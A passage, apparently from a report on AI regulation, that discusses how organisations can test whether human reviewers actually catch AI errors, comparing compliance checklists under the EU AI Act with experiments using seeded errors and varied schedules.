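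One proposal is to assign people to different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. With twelve monthly periods, this requires at least 24 people, one for each schedule, and far more for precise results. An organisation with few reviewers may do better to split them into one group that always has the AI and one that never does. The organisation could then measure the overall effect, but not what caused it.

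If the benefit shrinks over time, reviewers may be following the AI too much or ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Planting errors in the AI's output would also help, because reviewers who follow the AI too much should catch fewer errors and wrongly change fewer correct outputs, while those who ignore it should wrongly change more.

### Checklists and experiments as proof of compliance

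Organisations could use these tests to show that they comply with laws requiring human oversight, but regulators may accept much less. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between simple checklists and full experiments.

A checklist might cover whether the reviewer is trained, whether anyone has told her that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether she has a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act (2025)* includes a check that a human operator can take control at any time. Such checks are quick and can expose serious faults, such as a missing stop button. But an organisation can pass them all with reviewers who never catch an error. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, defines effective oversight as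 human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and a checklist can't measure that impact.

An AI system can formally meet a requirement to send uncertain outputs to a person while sending very few. Yorke applied the same rule to all eight GPT-4o setups, flagging any answer that scored below 0.99 for human review. All eight would meet the requirement on paper, and they were about equally accurate, at 68% to 70%, but the share of answers they flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41%. Yorke also examined 37 British and EU policy documents and found that they expect testing and oversight but don't consistently cover how organisations choose which outputs to send for review.

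Some companies use online tools that tell them what the AI Act requires. According to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers (2026)*, many of these tools stop where a company would need to produce evidence, including evidence about human oversight.

Experiments provide that evidence, but Langer and colleagues warn that they are expensive. They require people who know how to design and interpret studies, which small businesses may struggle to afford. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the experiments, since an update to the AI or a change of staff could make the results out of date.

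Some requirements also have no agreed right answer to test against. An agency can plant a misread payslip because everyone accepts what the payslip says, but an unfair decision is harder to plant because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Unfairness may also appear only across hundreds of decisions, so a reviewer who sees one at a time could miss it however carefully she works.

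Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. That saves money, but a review that exists in name only can still clearly pass a checklist. For decisions that can seriously harm people, it would be better to use the checklist to rule out reviewers who lack the authority or information to correct the AI, and then test the rest with seeded errors. This needn't be a large research project, but a firm that reviews 20 cases a month and seeds two errors among them would take more than four years to reach 100 seeded errors, so small firms using the same AI would have to pool their results.

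The organisation also has to set the pass mark in advance. Langer and colleagues point out that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. An organisation that chooses the seeded errors itself can pass by choosing obvious ones, so a regulator or outside auditor should pick them and keep them secret until the test is over.
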